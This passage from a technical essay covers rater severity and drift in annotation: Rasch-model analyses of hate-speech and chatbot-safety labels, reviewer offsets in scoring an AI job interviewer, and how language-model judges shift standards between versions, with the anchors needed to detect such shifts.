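Correcting the scale doesn't improve predictions of which response a rater will choose. As long as a rater's slope is positive, the corrected scores rank their responses in the same order as before. Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM, where accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without the individual corrections. This is another form of the cancellation result, since subtracting one corrected score from another removes the offset β_j. Most of the method's benefit came from the offsets. Shrinking them alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and adding the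 slopes contributed about one more percentage point. A project that collects only choices would therefore get little from correcting the offsets.

PEBS also has no term for time. Each rater has one slope and one offset for the whole project, so if someone becomes 10 points more lenient halfway through, the estimate will fall near the middle and be wrong by about 5 points in each half. Raj tested corrections estimated from earlier ratings on later ones, and they still reduced the error by 7.6%. This suggests raters' scales were fairly stable in PRISM. But its raters gave between 6 and 144 ratings each, far fewer than an annotator produces in months of full-time work.

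An analyst could extend the method by estimating a new offset each week and pulling it towards the same rater's previous one, as Uto did for essay scorers. Drift shared by all raters would be harder to handle, because if they all become more lenient together, the average that PEBS pulls them towards moves too. Keeping the reward model fixed would provide a baseline for the weekly offsets, but only on old responses that raters score again. On new responses, a rise in every offset could also mean that the chatbot had improved in ways the old reward model doesn't capture.

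## Safety and hate-speech labels on an absolute scale

A rater's severity cancels out in paired comparisons like Llama 2's, but it has its full effect on a safety label, which compares a single item with a threshold. When the rater's threshold shifts, some labels change.

In the two-category Rasch model, the chance that a rater calls an item unsafe is

P(unsafe) = σ(θ − ρ)

where θ is now how harmful the item is, so a severe rater (one with a high ρ) gives *fewer* unsafe labels.

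If ρ rises from 0 to 0.5 logits, an item at θ = 0 gets an unsafe label 38% of the time instead of 50%. In a batch of 10,000 borderline items spread evenly between θ = −1 and θ = 1, the number marked unsafe falls from 5,000 to about 3,900.

Labels on clear cases change less, but the overall unsafe rate can still be misleading. For example, a developer might test a chatbot on 1,000 responses, of which 850 are clearly safe (θ = −4), 100 are borderline (θ = 0) and 50 are clearly unsafe (θ = 3). The same half-logit rise would lower the measured unsafe rate from 11.3% to 9.3%, a drop of about a sixth, even though the chatbot had not changed.

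### How the Measuring Hate Speech corpus links its annotators

Estimating ρ is harder when thousands of people each do a little work. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset built for this situation, with 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit labeled by 11,143 annotators from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The team first defined seven levels for the scale, from supportive speech through neutral speech to calls for genocide, and picked ten example comments for each, which gave them a reference set of 70 comments. They then wrote ten survey items, including items on whether a comment is disrespectful, whether it dehumanizes a group, whether it calls for violence, and whether it is hate speech.

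The ten items differ in difficulty, like exam questions. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) estimated difficulties from −2.62 logits for negative sentiment to 3.11 for genocide, so a comment has to be far more hateful to get a "yes" on genocide than on negative sentiment. Using all ten items separates comments that a single yes/no question would group together. The share of annotators who answered "yes" to the hate speech question explained only 36% of the variation in the final scores.

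Each annotator received 20 ordinary comments and six from the reference set. The ordinary comments came in groups of four, and each group went to four annotators, so an annotator's five groups linked them directly to at most 15 other people out of more than 11,000. The reference comments linked annotators who shared no ordinary comments, because each reference comment had 500 to 1,200 ratings and so a well-measured place on the scale.

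The published estimates also show what a half-logit shift would do to real comments. The yes/no hate speech question has a difficulty of 0.86, so the chance of a "yes" is σ(θ − 0.86 − ρ). The table uses Kennedy and colleagues' example comments. (Their earlier version of the scale had a separate level for bias.)

| Level of the comment | Score θ | "Yes" at severity 0 | "Yes" at severity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
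| Neutral | −0.50 | 20% | 13% |
| Bias | 0.90 | 51% | 39% |
| Hostility | 1.18 | 58% | 46% |
| Dehumanization | 1.51 | 66% | 54% |
| Violence | 2.55 | 84% | 77% |
| Genocide | 2.69 | 86% | 79% |

In a large pool, the majority label on the bias and hostility comments would flip from hateful to not hateful. Anchors drawn only from the most extreme comments would show a smaller change and no flipped labels.

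### What severity adds to agreement

Sachdeva and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on every survey item in the corpus. Many projects would take agreement this low as a sign that the labels were unusable.

Low agreement can come from erratic annotators or from consistent ones with different thresholds. For example, two annotators with severities of −1 and 1 would call an item at θ = 0 hateful 73% and 27% of the time, respectively. They would agree on 39% of such items, less than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Their labels are still informative because each annotator is more likely to say "hateful" when the comment is worse.

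Kennedy and colleagues used infit to find erratic annotators and removed those whose value fell outside the range 0.37 to 1.9. They also removed people who worked too fast, had extreme severities or failed other checks. That left 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments. They estimated the reliability of the severity estimates at 0.94, meaning that about 6% of their variation was error.

This figure is probably too high because the model treats a rater's answers to the ten items as independent, but someone who misreads a sarcastic comment will get several of them wrong together. Kennedy and colleagues suggest estimating reliability more accurately with a "rater bundle" model, which allows for this dependence.

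The corpus can't be used to measure drift, because the median annotator finished in 49 minutes and the model gives each person one severity. But the reference comments would make good anchors for later rounds of labeling. A hundred annotators a week would supply 600 reference ratings per item, enough to estimate the pool's severity with a standard error of about 0.1 logits. If different people signed up each week, chance differences between them could add about the same amount of error.

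### The DICES conversations

Google researchers avoided the linking problem by having every rater judge every conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the United States to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 supplied 36,400 sets of ratings. A rater is counted as judging a conversation unsafe if they answered "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations.

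All the raters in the DICES-350 dataset judged the same conversations, so differences in how often they marked conversations unsafe can't come from which conversations they were assigned. A 2025 Rasch analysis of the dataset found that Asian raters marked 39.1% of conversations unsafe, White raters 28.7%, and all other raters 33.9%.

The 10.4-point gap is quite uncertain despite the 36,400 ratings, because it compares only 21 Asian raters with 25 White raters. The ratings are not independent, since one strict person affects 350 of them. The standard error would be 0.7 points if they were independent, but it is about 6 points if individual unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. The 95% interval then runs from −1 to 22 points.

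The 2025 analysis dealt with this by including a term for each rater. It put White raters 1.05 logits below Asian raters, with a standard error of 0.47, so the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 1.97, or from a slight difference to a very large one. The model also let the gap vary by topic. If the model was coded in the usual way, the 1.05 applies only to the baseline topic, conversations about gender and sexuality. For health conversations, the estimated gap shrinks to 0.37.

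In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted a different model to these ratings and two earlier rounds, with 252 raters in all. They found strong effects of race in combination with gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. An overall gap between Asian and White raters may therefore be an average over subgroups that rate quite differently.

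Individual raters can differ more than the groups do. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues analysed five randomly chosen DICES raters on 100 conversations. The raters' severities spanned 2.49 logits, although the fit statistics suggested that each rater was consistent. If the least severe rater marked a conversation unsafe half the time, the most severe would mark it unsafe 8% of the time.

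Giving each rater a single severity is also a simplification. Niu and colleagues found signs that the safety questions measure several things, so a rater could be strict about misinformation and relaxed about politics. One of their six items was the overall label, which depends on the answers to the other questions, so the analysis partly counts the same answers twice.

None of these results measures drift, because each of the 104 raters judged each conversation once. If the raters saw the conversations in different orders, and the data included those orders, an analyst could compare the first and second halves of each rater's work. With 175 conversations in each half, the standard error of the change would be roughly 0.25 logits, so a half-logit change in one rater would be barely detectable.

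The two earlier rounds are more promising for detecting drift. In each, 96 raters worked on the same 990 conversations, and Homan and colleagues report that 13 people took part in both. The second round used a different balance of US and Indian raters, so an overall difference between the rounds might reflect that change rather than drift. Comparing the 13 returning raters' labels across rounds would be a better test. Each round's raters judged about a third of the conversations on average, so if conversations were assigned at random, a returning rater would have judged around 115 of them in both rounds.

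### Severity as error or as perspective

Researchers disagree about whether to remove rater severity from safety labels, and both views appear in papers on the hate speech corpus. In 2020, Kennedy and colleagues called the severity parameter "survey interpretation bias" and adjusted the scores to eliminate it. In 2022, Sachdeva and colleagues, including all four of the earlier authors, used the same equation but described the parameter as the annotator's perspective.

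The case for removing rater severity is that most items get only a few raters, chosen largely by chance. If three raters with a severity of −1 judge an item at θ = 0, the majority calls it unsafe 82% of the time, compared with 18% for three raters with a severity of 1. Since the label depends on who happened to be working, it's hard to see whose perspective it respects.

Aroyo and colleagues reject the assumption that rater differences are a bias to remove by default. In one DICES conversation, for example, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, and suggest that the history of racial violence explains the difference. They chose the conversation as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such gaps are.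 But if a developer treated the Black raters' answers as error, the chatbot would learn that the reply was acceptable.

The adjustment also replaces each rater's standard with one that depends on who was recruited. Analysts usually set the average severity to zero, so the adjusted score is roughly what an average member of the pool would give. In the hate speech corpus, more than 80% of the annotators identified as White. Suppose one group of raters has a severity of 0 and another has a severity of −1. The average severity is −0.2 if the second group makes up 20% of the pool and −0.5 if it makes up half. The same comment would get a score 0.3 logits higher in the evenly split pool.

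Subtracting severity removes only a rater's general tendency to see more or less harm, and leaves differences about particular content. Sachdeva and colleagues cite evidence that annotators were more likely to see hate in speech about groups they belonged to. If a Black rater with average overall severity marks the lynching conversation unsafe, the adjustment would not change that label.

Developers can also put off the decision. Kennedy and colleagues trained neural networks that take the annotator's severity as an input alongside the comment. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that developers can then use such a network to predict how an annotator of any chosen severity would label a new comment.

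Much of the dispute depends on what the project asked its raters to do. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes crowd raters, who report how harmful something seems to them, from trained raters, who apply a written guideline. For crowd raters, the paper tests whether a person's higher scores go with a higher chance of a real violation and whether the scores separate violations from harmless items, without assuming that raters share a common scale.

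When raters are asked whether content breaks a rule, a rater whose threshold always differs from the experts' is misapplying the rule, or the rule is vague. That lasting difference is part of the answer the project wanted if raters are asked whether they find the content harmful. Real tasks mix the two questions. *Just a Strange Pic*, by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, examines 5,372 comments from people who judged the safety of AI-generated images. Annotators often drew on moral and emotional reasons that the official categories left out, and visual distortions also affected how harmful they found an image. A developer might want to learn from the moral reasons but would probably not want to count a badly drawn hand as a safety violation.

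### Correcting only a rater's change

A middle position is to correct raters only for drift from their own baseline. If a rater's severity was ρ₀ at the start and is ρ_t now, the analyst adds ρ_t − ρ₀ to the log-odds of an unsafe label. The table shows the result for an item at θ = 0 when Rater A drifts from a severity of −0.5 to 0 and Rater B stays at 0.5.

| Rater | First month | Sixth month, no correction | All severity removed | Only the change removed |
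|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| B | 38% | 38% | 50% | 38% |

Removing all severity from the labels eliminates the difference between raters A and B, while removing only the change in severity restores A's original standard and keeps the initial difference between the two raters.

Preserving a rater's stable differences and correcting only changes assumes that stable differences are legitimate and changes are errors, and neither is always true. A rater who misread the instructions on the first day can be wrong in the same way for a year. Aroyo and colleagues, who argue for keeping rater differences, still removed people who gave every conversation the same label, even though their ratings were perfectly stable. A project needs to check a rater's baseline before deciding to protect it.

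Raters can also change for good reasons. Kennedy and colleagues underlined known slurs and showed a short explanation when annotators moved the cursor over them, because some annotators would not have recognised the terms. Someone who learns a coded slur this way will mark more comments as hateful. Correcting their labels back to baseline would mean treating what they learned as drift.

Turnover can shift the pool's average severity even if no individual rater changes. If five of ten raters leave and their replacements are each half a logit more severe than the raters they replace, the average rises by 0.25 logits. The correction doesn't remove this shift, so a project would also have to keep the makeup of the pool steady or reweight the labels.

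To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-logit change in one rater, a project needs about 250 anchor judgments from that rater in each period, even if every anchor has a 50% chance of being labeled unsafe. Measuring drift common to all raters takes fewer judgments from each rater, because the same 25 raters can judge ten anchors each in both periods, so it makes sense to correct common drift first.

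Given those limits, the middle position seems a reasonable default for projects that ask people for their own views. When raters apply a written rule, the experts' key is a better baseline than a rater's first month of labels. In either case, someone should ask the rater what changed before adjusting anything.

### When the safety policy changes

Developers also change the standard on purpose. If κ is the threshold in the written policy, the chance of an unsafe label becomes σ(θ − κ − ρ). A stricter policy that lowers κ by half a logit has exactly the same effect on labels as an equal drop in every rater's severity. An anchor's correct label may change under the new policy even though its text doesn't, so the anchor can no longer be used to distinguish drift from raters following the new policy.

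Suppose a project has 200 anchors and its raters match the key on 90% of them. A new policy then changes the correct label on 40. Raters who apply the new policy as accurately as the old one will still match an updated key 90% of the time. Against the old key, they will match 90% of the 160 unaffected anchors but only 10% of the other 40, or 74% overall. A supervisor who had not updated the key would mistake this drop for severe drift, and correcting the raters to match the old key would undo the policy change.

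When the policy changes, experts should relabel only the anchors that the new rule affects. The rest keep their labels, so the project can keep using them to measure drift. For example, if the policy tightened only the rules on medical advice, raters should label the hate-speech anchors as they did before.

However, a stricter rule on one topic could make raters more alert to others, since Wang and colleagues found that annotation guidelines influenced both which images people flagged and the moral reasons they gave. To measure this effect, a project could randomly assign raters to the old or new policy for a week and give both groups the same items. The results would also show which of the old training labels need replacing.

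The correct label can change even if the policy doesn't. An old comment can become more hateful to readers as its words take on new meanings. Kennedy and colleagues collected their comments in 2019, before "kung flu" became a racist name for COVID-19, and they propose updating the list of slurs as such terms appear. Experts should therefore review hate-speech anchors from time to time, and the project should retire any whose meaning has shifted.

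No published case from 2025 or 2026 seems to show how raters labeled the same items before and after a developer changed its safety policy. The work of Mishra and colleagues is relevant only in principle. They measure the same crowd ratings against either a guideline or the crowd's own judgment, and a rater can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Florida's 2012 writing test is still a better-documented example of a changed standard. A labeling project can at least record the policy version with every label, so that later analysts know which rule the rater was meant to apply.

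## Two reviewers of an AI interviewer

When reviewers come and go, a company that compares average scores over time may mistake a new reviewer for a change in the work. This happened at micro1, a recruiting firm whose AI agent, Zara, interviews job candidates by voice and video. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Liu Zhang and Mark Esposito analysed 2,611 recorded interviews, which the firm's reviewers scored in 14 batches from March to August 2026. (Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to platform.coop, so this isn't an independent evaluation of the agent.)

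The reviewers used a checklist with nine parts, including conversation structure, latency (how long the agent takes to reply), freezes, and whether sound and picture stay in sync. A recording's score on each part is the share of items it passed. The overall index is the average of the nine scores, expressed in standard deviations. Reviewer A worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and took over roughly half the work. Reviewer A scored part of every batch, and a third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch.

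### How the new reviewer hid the agent's progress

Within the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The raw average for all reviewers was practically flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for who scored what, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.102 a month, with a standard error of 0.021. A's scores alone, which don't need this adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month.

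Apart from noise, the average score of a batch is the sum of two things:

batch average = agent's quality + Σ (reviewer's share of the batch × reviewer's offset)

The offset is how far a reviewer's scores lie from A's, so A's own offset is 0 and B's is −0.79. On 9 May, A scored the whole batch. On 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%. Setting the agent's quality on 9 May to zero gives:

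| | 9 May | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's quality, on A's scale | 0 | 0.48 |
| Effect of the reviewer mix | 0 | 0.43 × −0.79 = −0.34 |
| Raw batch average | 0 | 0.14 |

(The published rise in the raw average is 0.13 because of rounding.) Most of the distortion came in the 21 May batch, when B and the third reviewer first took part and the mix of reviewers lowered the average by about 0.36. An unchanged agent would have appeared to get sharply worse that week.

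The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in the index. Adding the reviewers to the model raised this to 16.2%. So a recording's score depended much more on who watched it than on when the interview took place, although most of the variation was between individual interviews.

A change of staff can also exaggerate progress. Sauer, Peterjohn and Link (1994), in *Observer differences in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, found differences between observers for half of the 369 species they examined. For many species, later observers tended to count more birds than earlier ones, so analyses that ignored these differences gave an overly optimistic view of bird populations.

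Preference labels have the same weakness, even though a rater's general severity cancels out when they compare two responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts had compared the same pairs of AI responses. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The ranking stayed the same, but Jha estimates that with ten models spread evenly over the same range, at least one would change places 86% of the time. A developer who replaces crowdworkers with experts between two evaluations could therefore see a model's win rate move by two points even though the model hasn't changed.

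### Separating the agent from its reviewers

Zhang and Esposito estimated the agent's progress in two stages. The first fits this model to the individual scores by least squares:

score = θ_t + γ_r + error

θ_t is the agent's quality in batch t and γ_r is the offset of reviewer r. Because A and B both worked on nine of the batches, the difference between their averages within those batches gives B's offset. A's presence in all 14 puts every batch on one scale.

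The second stage smooths the 14 estimates, which are noisy because interviews differ so much:

estimate_t = μ_t + sampling error

μ_(t+1) = μ_t + random step

Uto used this kind of tie for raters' severities, and here it is applied to the agent's quality. The estimated standard deviation of the random step is 0.075 for one week, or about 0.11 for two. If an analyst knew the agent's true level two weeks ago and now saw a jump, the smoothed estimate would include about 79% of the jump with 260 new recordings, but only about 33% with 35, as in the incomplete final batch. The smoothed index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between 29 March and 10 August, with a standard error of 0.07.

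The same model can be used to estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. After about five weeks without a new batch, the uncertainty about the agent's quality would reach 0.20 standard deviations, the biggest change Zhang and Esposito measured around a software release. The five-week estimate is very rough because there are so few batches, and its 95% interval runs from one week to 21.

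The first stage assumes that A and B scored equally difficult interviews. They worked on the same batches but, judging by the counts, scored different recordings. On 27 July, A scored 147 of the 335 recordings in the batch and B scored the other 188. If B got the harder interviews, part of the 0.79 gap would reflect the interviews instead of B's severity. A's upward trend doesn't rule this out, because A would then have had the easier half of each batch from late May onwards, which could have raised A's scores.

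Technical trouble in B's recordings is unlikely to explain the gap. It should have led to different scores for freezes and for keeping sound and picture in sync, but the two reviewers scored these similarly. They disagreed mainly on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Having both reviewers score the same 20 recordings in each shared batch would have measured the gap without assuming that their recordings were similar, and would have added only 180 scores to about 2,000.

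Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, used ratings from professional translators to simulate repeated evaluations of machine translation systems. For English–German, having the same rater judge every system's translation of a document roughly doubled the chance that a repeat evaluation would confirm all the significant differences between systems. A company following one agent could similarly give each reviewer a shuffled mix of old and new recordings.

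Riley and colleagues also found that results became more stable when they rescaled each rater's scores to the same mean and standard deviation. Rescaling this way would be a mistake at micro1, where B saw only the later and better versions of the agent. Suppose A scores 1,000 recordings of quality 0, and then A and B each score 500 recordings of quality 0.5. Subtracting each reviewer's average leaves a rise of only 0.33 instead of 0.5, because it treats B's recordings as average in quality. The batch model avoids this by comparing B's scores only with A's from the same period.

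### Why one correction per reviewer fails

B was much stricter about latency, where the gap was −1.40 standard deviations, than about conversation structure, where it was −0.13. Adding 0.79 to all of B's scores would have left them 0.61 too low on latency and 0.66 too high on structure. With B scoring half of each batch, latency would have looked about 0.30 worse than it was on A's scale and structure about 0.33 better. Engineers might then have started working on latency, even though the share of interviews with a latency problem had fallen from 28% to 11%.

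B was more lenient than A on one measure, the flagging of critical failures such as a dropped session or lost data. Within the same batches, B's flag rate was 2.2 percentage points lower than A's. On A's scale, critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% around 9 May, then fell to 2.5% by August. The index was rising for much of that spring, so a manager who saw only the index would have missed the increase in critical failures.

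Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend estimating a separate offset for each part of the checklist and reporting the parts separately. Testing each part separately makes it harder to be sure of any one result. Five of the nine parts improved significantly at the usual 5% level, but only the improvement in conversation structure remained significant under the strictest correction for testing nine trends at once.

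### A gap that was not quite constant

The model also gives each reviewer one offset for the whole period. Zhang and Esposito checked this by estimating the gap between B and A in each shared batch:

| Batch | Gap, B minus A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | −0.66 | 0.18 |
| 1 June | −0.53 | 0.09 |
| 9 June | −0.76 | 0.11 |
| 17 June | −0.89 | 0.07 |
| 29 June | −0.90 | 0.09 |
| 13 July | −0.89 | 0.10 |
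| 27 July | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| 10 August | −0.68 | 0.06 |
| 24 August (incomplete) | −0.74 | 0.12 |

If the true gap had been constant, differences this large would occur by chance 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). At least one reviewer therefore seems to have drifted, though we can't tell which one from the gap. After subtracting sampling error, the true gap has a standard deviation of about 0.11 across batches. When B scores half a batch, this variation adds an error of roughly 0.05 to the batch's estimate.

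An error of 0.05 is small compared with a rise of 0.53 over several months, but it matters for individual batches. If the earlier calculation uses the 10 August gap of −0.68, the reviewer mix lowers the average by 0.29 instead of 0.34, and the agent's improvement since 9 May shrinks from 0.48 to about 0.42. The largest step in the adjusted index, 0.34 between 21 May and 1 June, is also less certain. B's scores were closest to A's on 1 June, so adding back the full 0.79 raised that batch too much, which accounts for about a quarter of the step.

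### What the reviewers could not reveal about themselves

The results would have looked much the same if the agent had not improved at all and both reviewers had become more lenient by a tenth of a standard deviation each month. The problem was worse before 21 May, when A was the only reviewer and any change in A's standard would have looked like a change in the agent. After that date, drift in A alone would have widened the gap between the two reviewers, but the gap was about the same on 10 August as on 21 May.

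Rescoring old recordings, as NAEP does with old papers, could have settled the question. If the firm had mixed 50 interviews from March into the August batch, leniency large enough to explain the whole rise should have been obvious. At the firm's reviewer pay rates, the 50 extra scores would have cost less than $700.

Zhang and Esposito instead looked at support tickets, which candidates file without the reviewers' involvement. From May to September, the number of interview-related tickets rose slightly while the number of interviews roughly doubled. Interview-related tickets fell by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews, and by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues.

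This makes it less likely that the whole improvement came from more lenient reviewers, but the tickets can't show how much of it did. A 10% fall in tickets can't be converted into standard deviations on the index, so it fits a real rise of 0.3 plus 0.2 of added leniency as well as it fits a real rise of 0.5. The number of tickets also depends on how readily candidates complain. If failures fall from 6% of interviews to 4%, and 10% of candidates who experience one file a ticket, tickets fall from 60 to 40 per 10,000 interviews. If the share who file rises from 10% to 15% over the same period, tickets stay at 60. Zhang and Esposito think the candidates who arrived over the summer, fewer of whom came through referrals, may have been readier to complain, in which case the tickets understate the improvement.

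The timing fits less well, because tickets per interview rose in June and July before they fell, whereas the index made its largest jump by 1 June. The firm's records show no software release near that jump. Zhang and Esposito suggest an unlogged change, an unannounced update by the supplier of the underlying model, or a different mix of interviews. Another possibility is that A's standard changed when a colleague joined, and the tickets contain no evidence against this.

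Stronger outside checks compare several versions of an agent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tested successive versions of a support agent on real customers. Versions that failed fewer of the bank's internal evaluations also got higher satisfaction scores. The two versions that improved most cut failures by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by about 37 points. Version 6 barely improved either measure. If the evaluations had only become more lenient over time, their results would not have tracked customers' answers in this way. At micro1, by contrast, both measures mostly moved in one direction, and any two things that changed steadily over the summer would have appeared to agree.

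Outside reports can also be slow and hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes user complaints in early 2026 that the company's coding agent had got worse. At first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problem. Engineers eventually traced it to three changes that affected different users at different times, and fixed the last one on 20 April, more than six weeks after the first went live. Users' standards can also drift, as the Chatbot Arena votes showed, so a rise in complaints doesn't prove that a product has got worse.

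## Language models as raters that change with each version

Language models now supply or check many labels that people once gave. A model doesn't get tired, but an update can suddenly change its standard. *Reliability of AI Agents* therefore treats each version of a model judge as a separate rater. A company that relies on one model has no overlap between raters, as micro1 has between its two reviewers, unless it runs the old and new versions on the same items. An update also shifts all of the company's labels together, causing common drift.

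### Twelve models as essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited twelve models from four providers after preregistering the hypotheses and methods. The models scored 2,377 student essays, each at least three times. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The rest were English essays that two trained people had also scored.

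On the ENEM essays, the most lenient model (Llama 3.3 70B) averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe (Claude Sonnet 4.6) averaged 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and may be too high or too low, but this doesn't affect the spread because all the models scored the same essays.

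On the English essays, the models' average scores spanned 15–33% of the scale, whereas the two trained people differed by about 1%. Eleven models will naturally span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the models' was 8 to 15 times as large.

Picking a good judge is unlikely to solve the problem for long, because advice about which model to use soon goes out of date. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, compared ten models with expert essay raters and favored ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since superseded all three.

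### What changed between versions

Sunkavalli's audit included five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows how far each model's average ENEM score was from the human average, and how agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa, changed from the older model to the newer one.

| Version change | Gap before | Gap after | Shift | Change in kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
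| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Agreement changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same.

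Agreement, measured by kappa, rose when the new version's average was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away. Llama's average went from 30 points above the human average to 40 below, so its distance barely changed and the 71-point shift did not show clearly in kappa. Correlation is even less useful for monitoring. Sonnet's correlation with the human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.53 in the update that lowered its scores by 133 points.

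The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so a team can't reuse the correction from the last update. Some of the shift may have come from the hosting service Sunkavalli used, because its software could have changed too. Partway through the study, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4. A team that hasn't saved an old version's scores on a fixed set of items may be unable to collect them later.

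### How many anchors a model judge needs

A team can check for a shift by having both versions score the same essays and testing whether the average difference is zero. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

The changes in individual essays' scores had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. If the standard deviation is 47 points, the average change across 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5, and a test would detect a 19-point shift only about 40% of the time. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7, and the test would almost certainly detect the shift.

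Correcting a shift takes more anchors than detecting a large one. If a school had graded one group of students with Sonnet 4.5 and the next, equally good group with Sonnet 4.6, it would have seen a false decline of 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false change to 0.1 points on average and kept it within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases. With 20 essays, that margin would probably be about 29 points (13 × √5).

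Two versions can be linked without human scores if both score the same anchors. Subtracting one version's average error from the other's cancels the human scores and leaves the average difference between the versions' scores. Human scores are still needed to check whether either version is right.

Sunkavalli added a constant to each model's scores, estimated from anchor essays scored by humans. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the remaining error is disagreement about particular essays, which a constant can't remove. Some of that disagreement comes from mistakes in the human scores.

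The disagreement matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibrating it on 100 anchors cut this to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

Sunkavalli added these tests of remedies after registration, and they cover one kind of work. Rewording the English instructions also changed which models were most severe, so a team should rerun its anchors whenever it edits the prompt.

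Running the same model repeatedly is no substitute for anchors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had a small Qwen model choose one response from each pair. Taking the majority of five runs raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes. Upgrading the model doesn't reliably help either. Successive releases of another model, MiniMax M2, brought no significant gain in accuracy, and the newest still changed 14.7% of its choices when the two responses swapped positions.

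### Watching for unannounced updates

The paired test works when a team knows the judge has changed. To catch unannounced changes, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixed human-labeled anchors into streams of 1,200 items. Changes in the product under evaluation can't affect these anchors.

After item 300, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the monitor detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one rescoring every five items, it detected the change in 100% of runs on chatbot responses and 83% on summaries. The number of rescorings after the change, 45 in the first setup and 180 in the second, probably matters more than the number of different anchors.

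This is far more than Sunkavalli's 20 essays, partly because the monitor compares the judge's scores on randomly drawn anchors with human labels, and the gap between the two varies from anchor to anchor. Comparing each new score with the old judge's score for the same anchor would remove some of that noise.

Continuous monitoring also needs a stricter test. When Li tested at the 5% level after every new anchor, 75% of the chatbot streams with no change had a false alarm. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. Each bet starts with 1 unit, which grows when the anchor scores move in the predicted direction and shrinks when they don't. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected amount stays at 1, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. Li ran ten bets on the chatbot data, one for each direction of change on each of five criteria, which limits the overall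 false-alarm rate to 10% however often the team checks.

With too few anchors, a team can also mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the monitor with 50 anchors wrongly flagged the product as the cause of the drop in chatbot scores in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and more frequent rescoring, this never happened on the chatbot data.

### Changes that a constant cannot correct

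Zhang and Yang (2026) avoided the hosting problem in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by storing fixed copies of three pairs of openly available models. The models scored machine-learning research proposals, and each update changed the scores differently.

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, on proposals at every quality level. A constant offset can correct most of that average shift.

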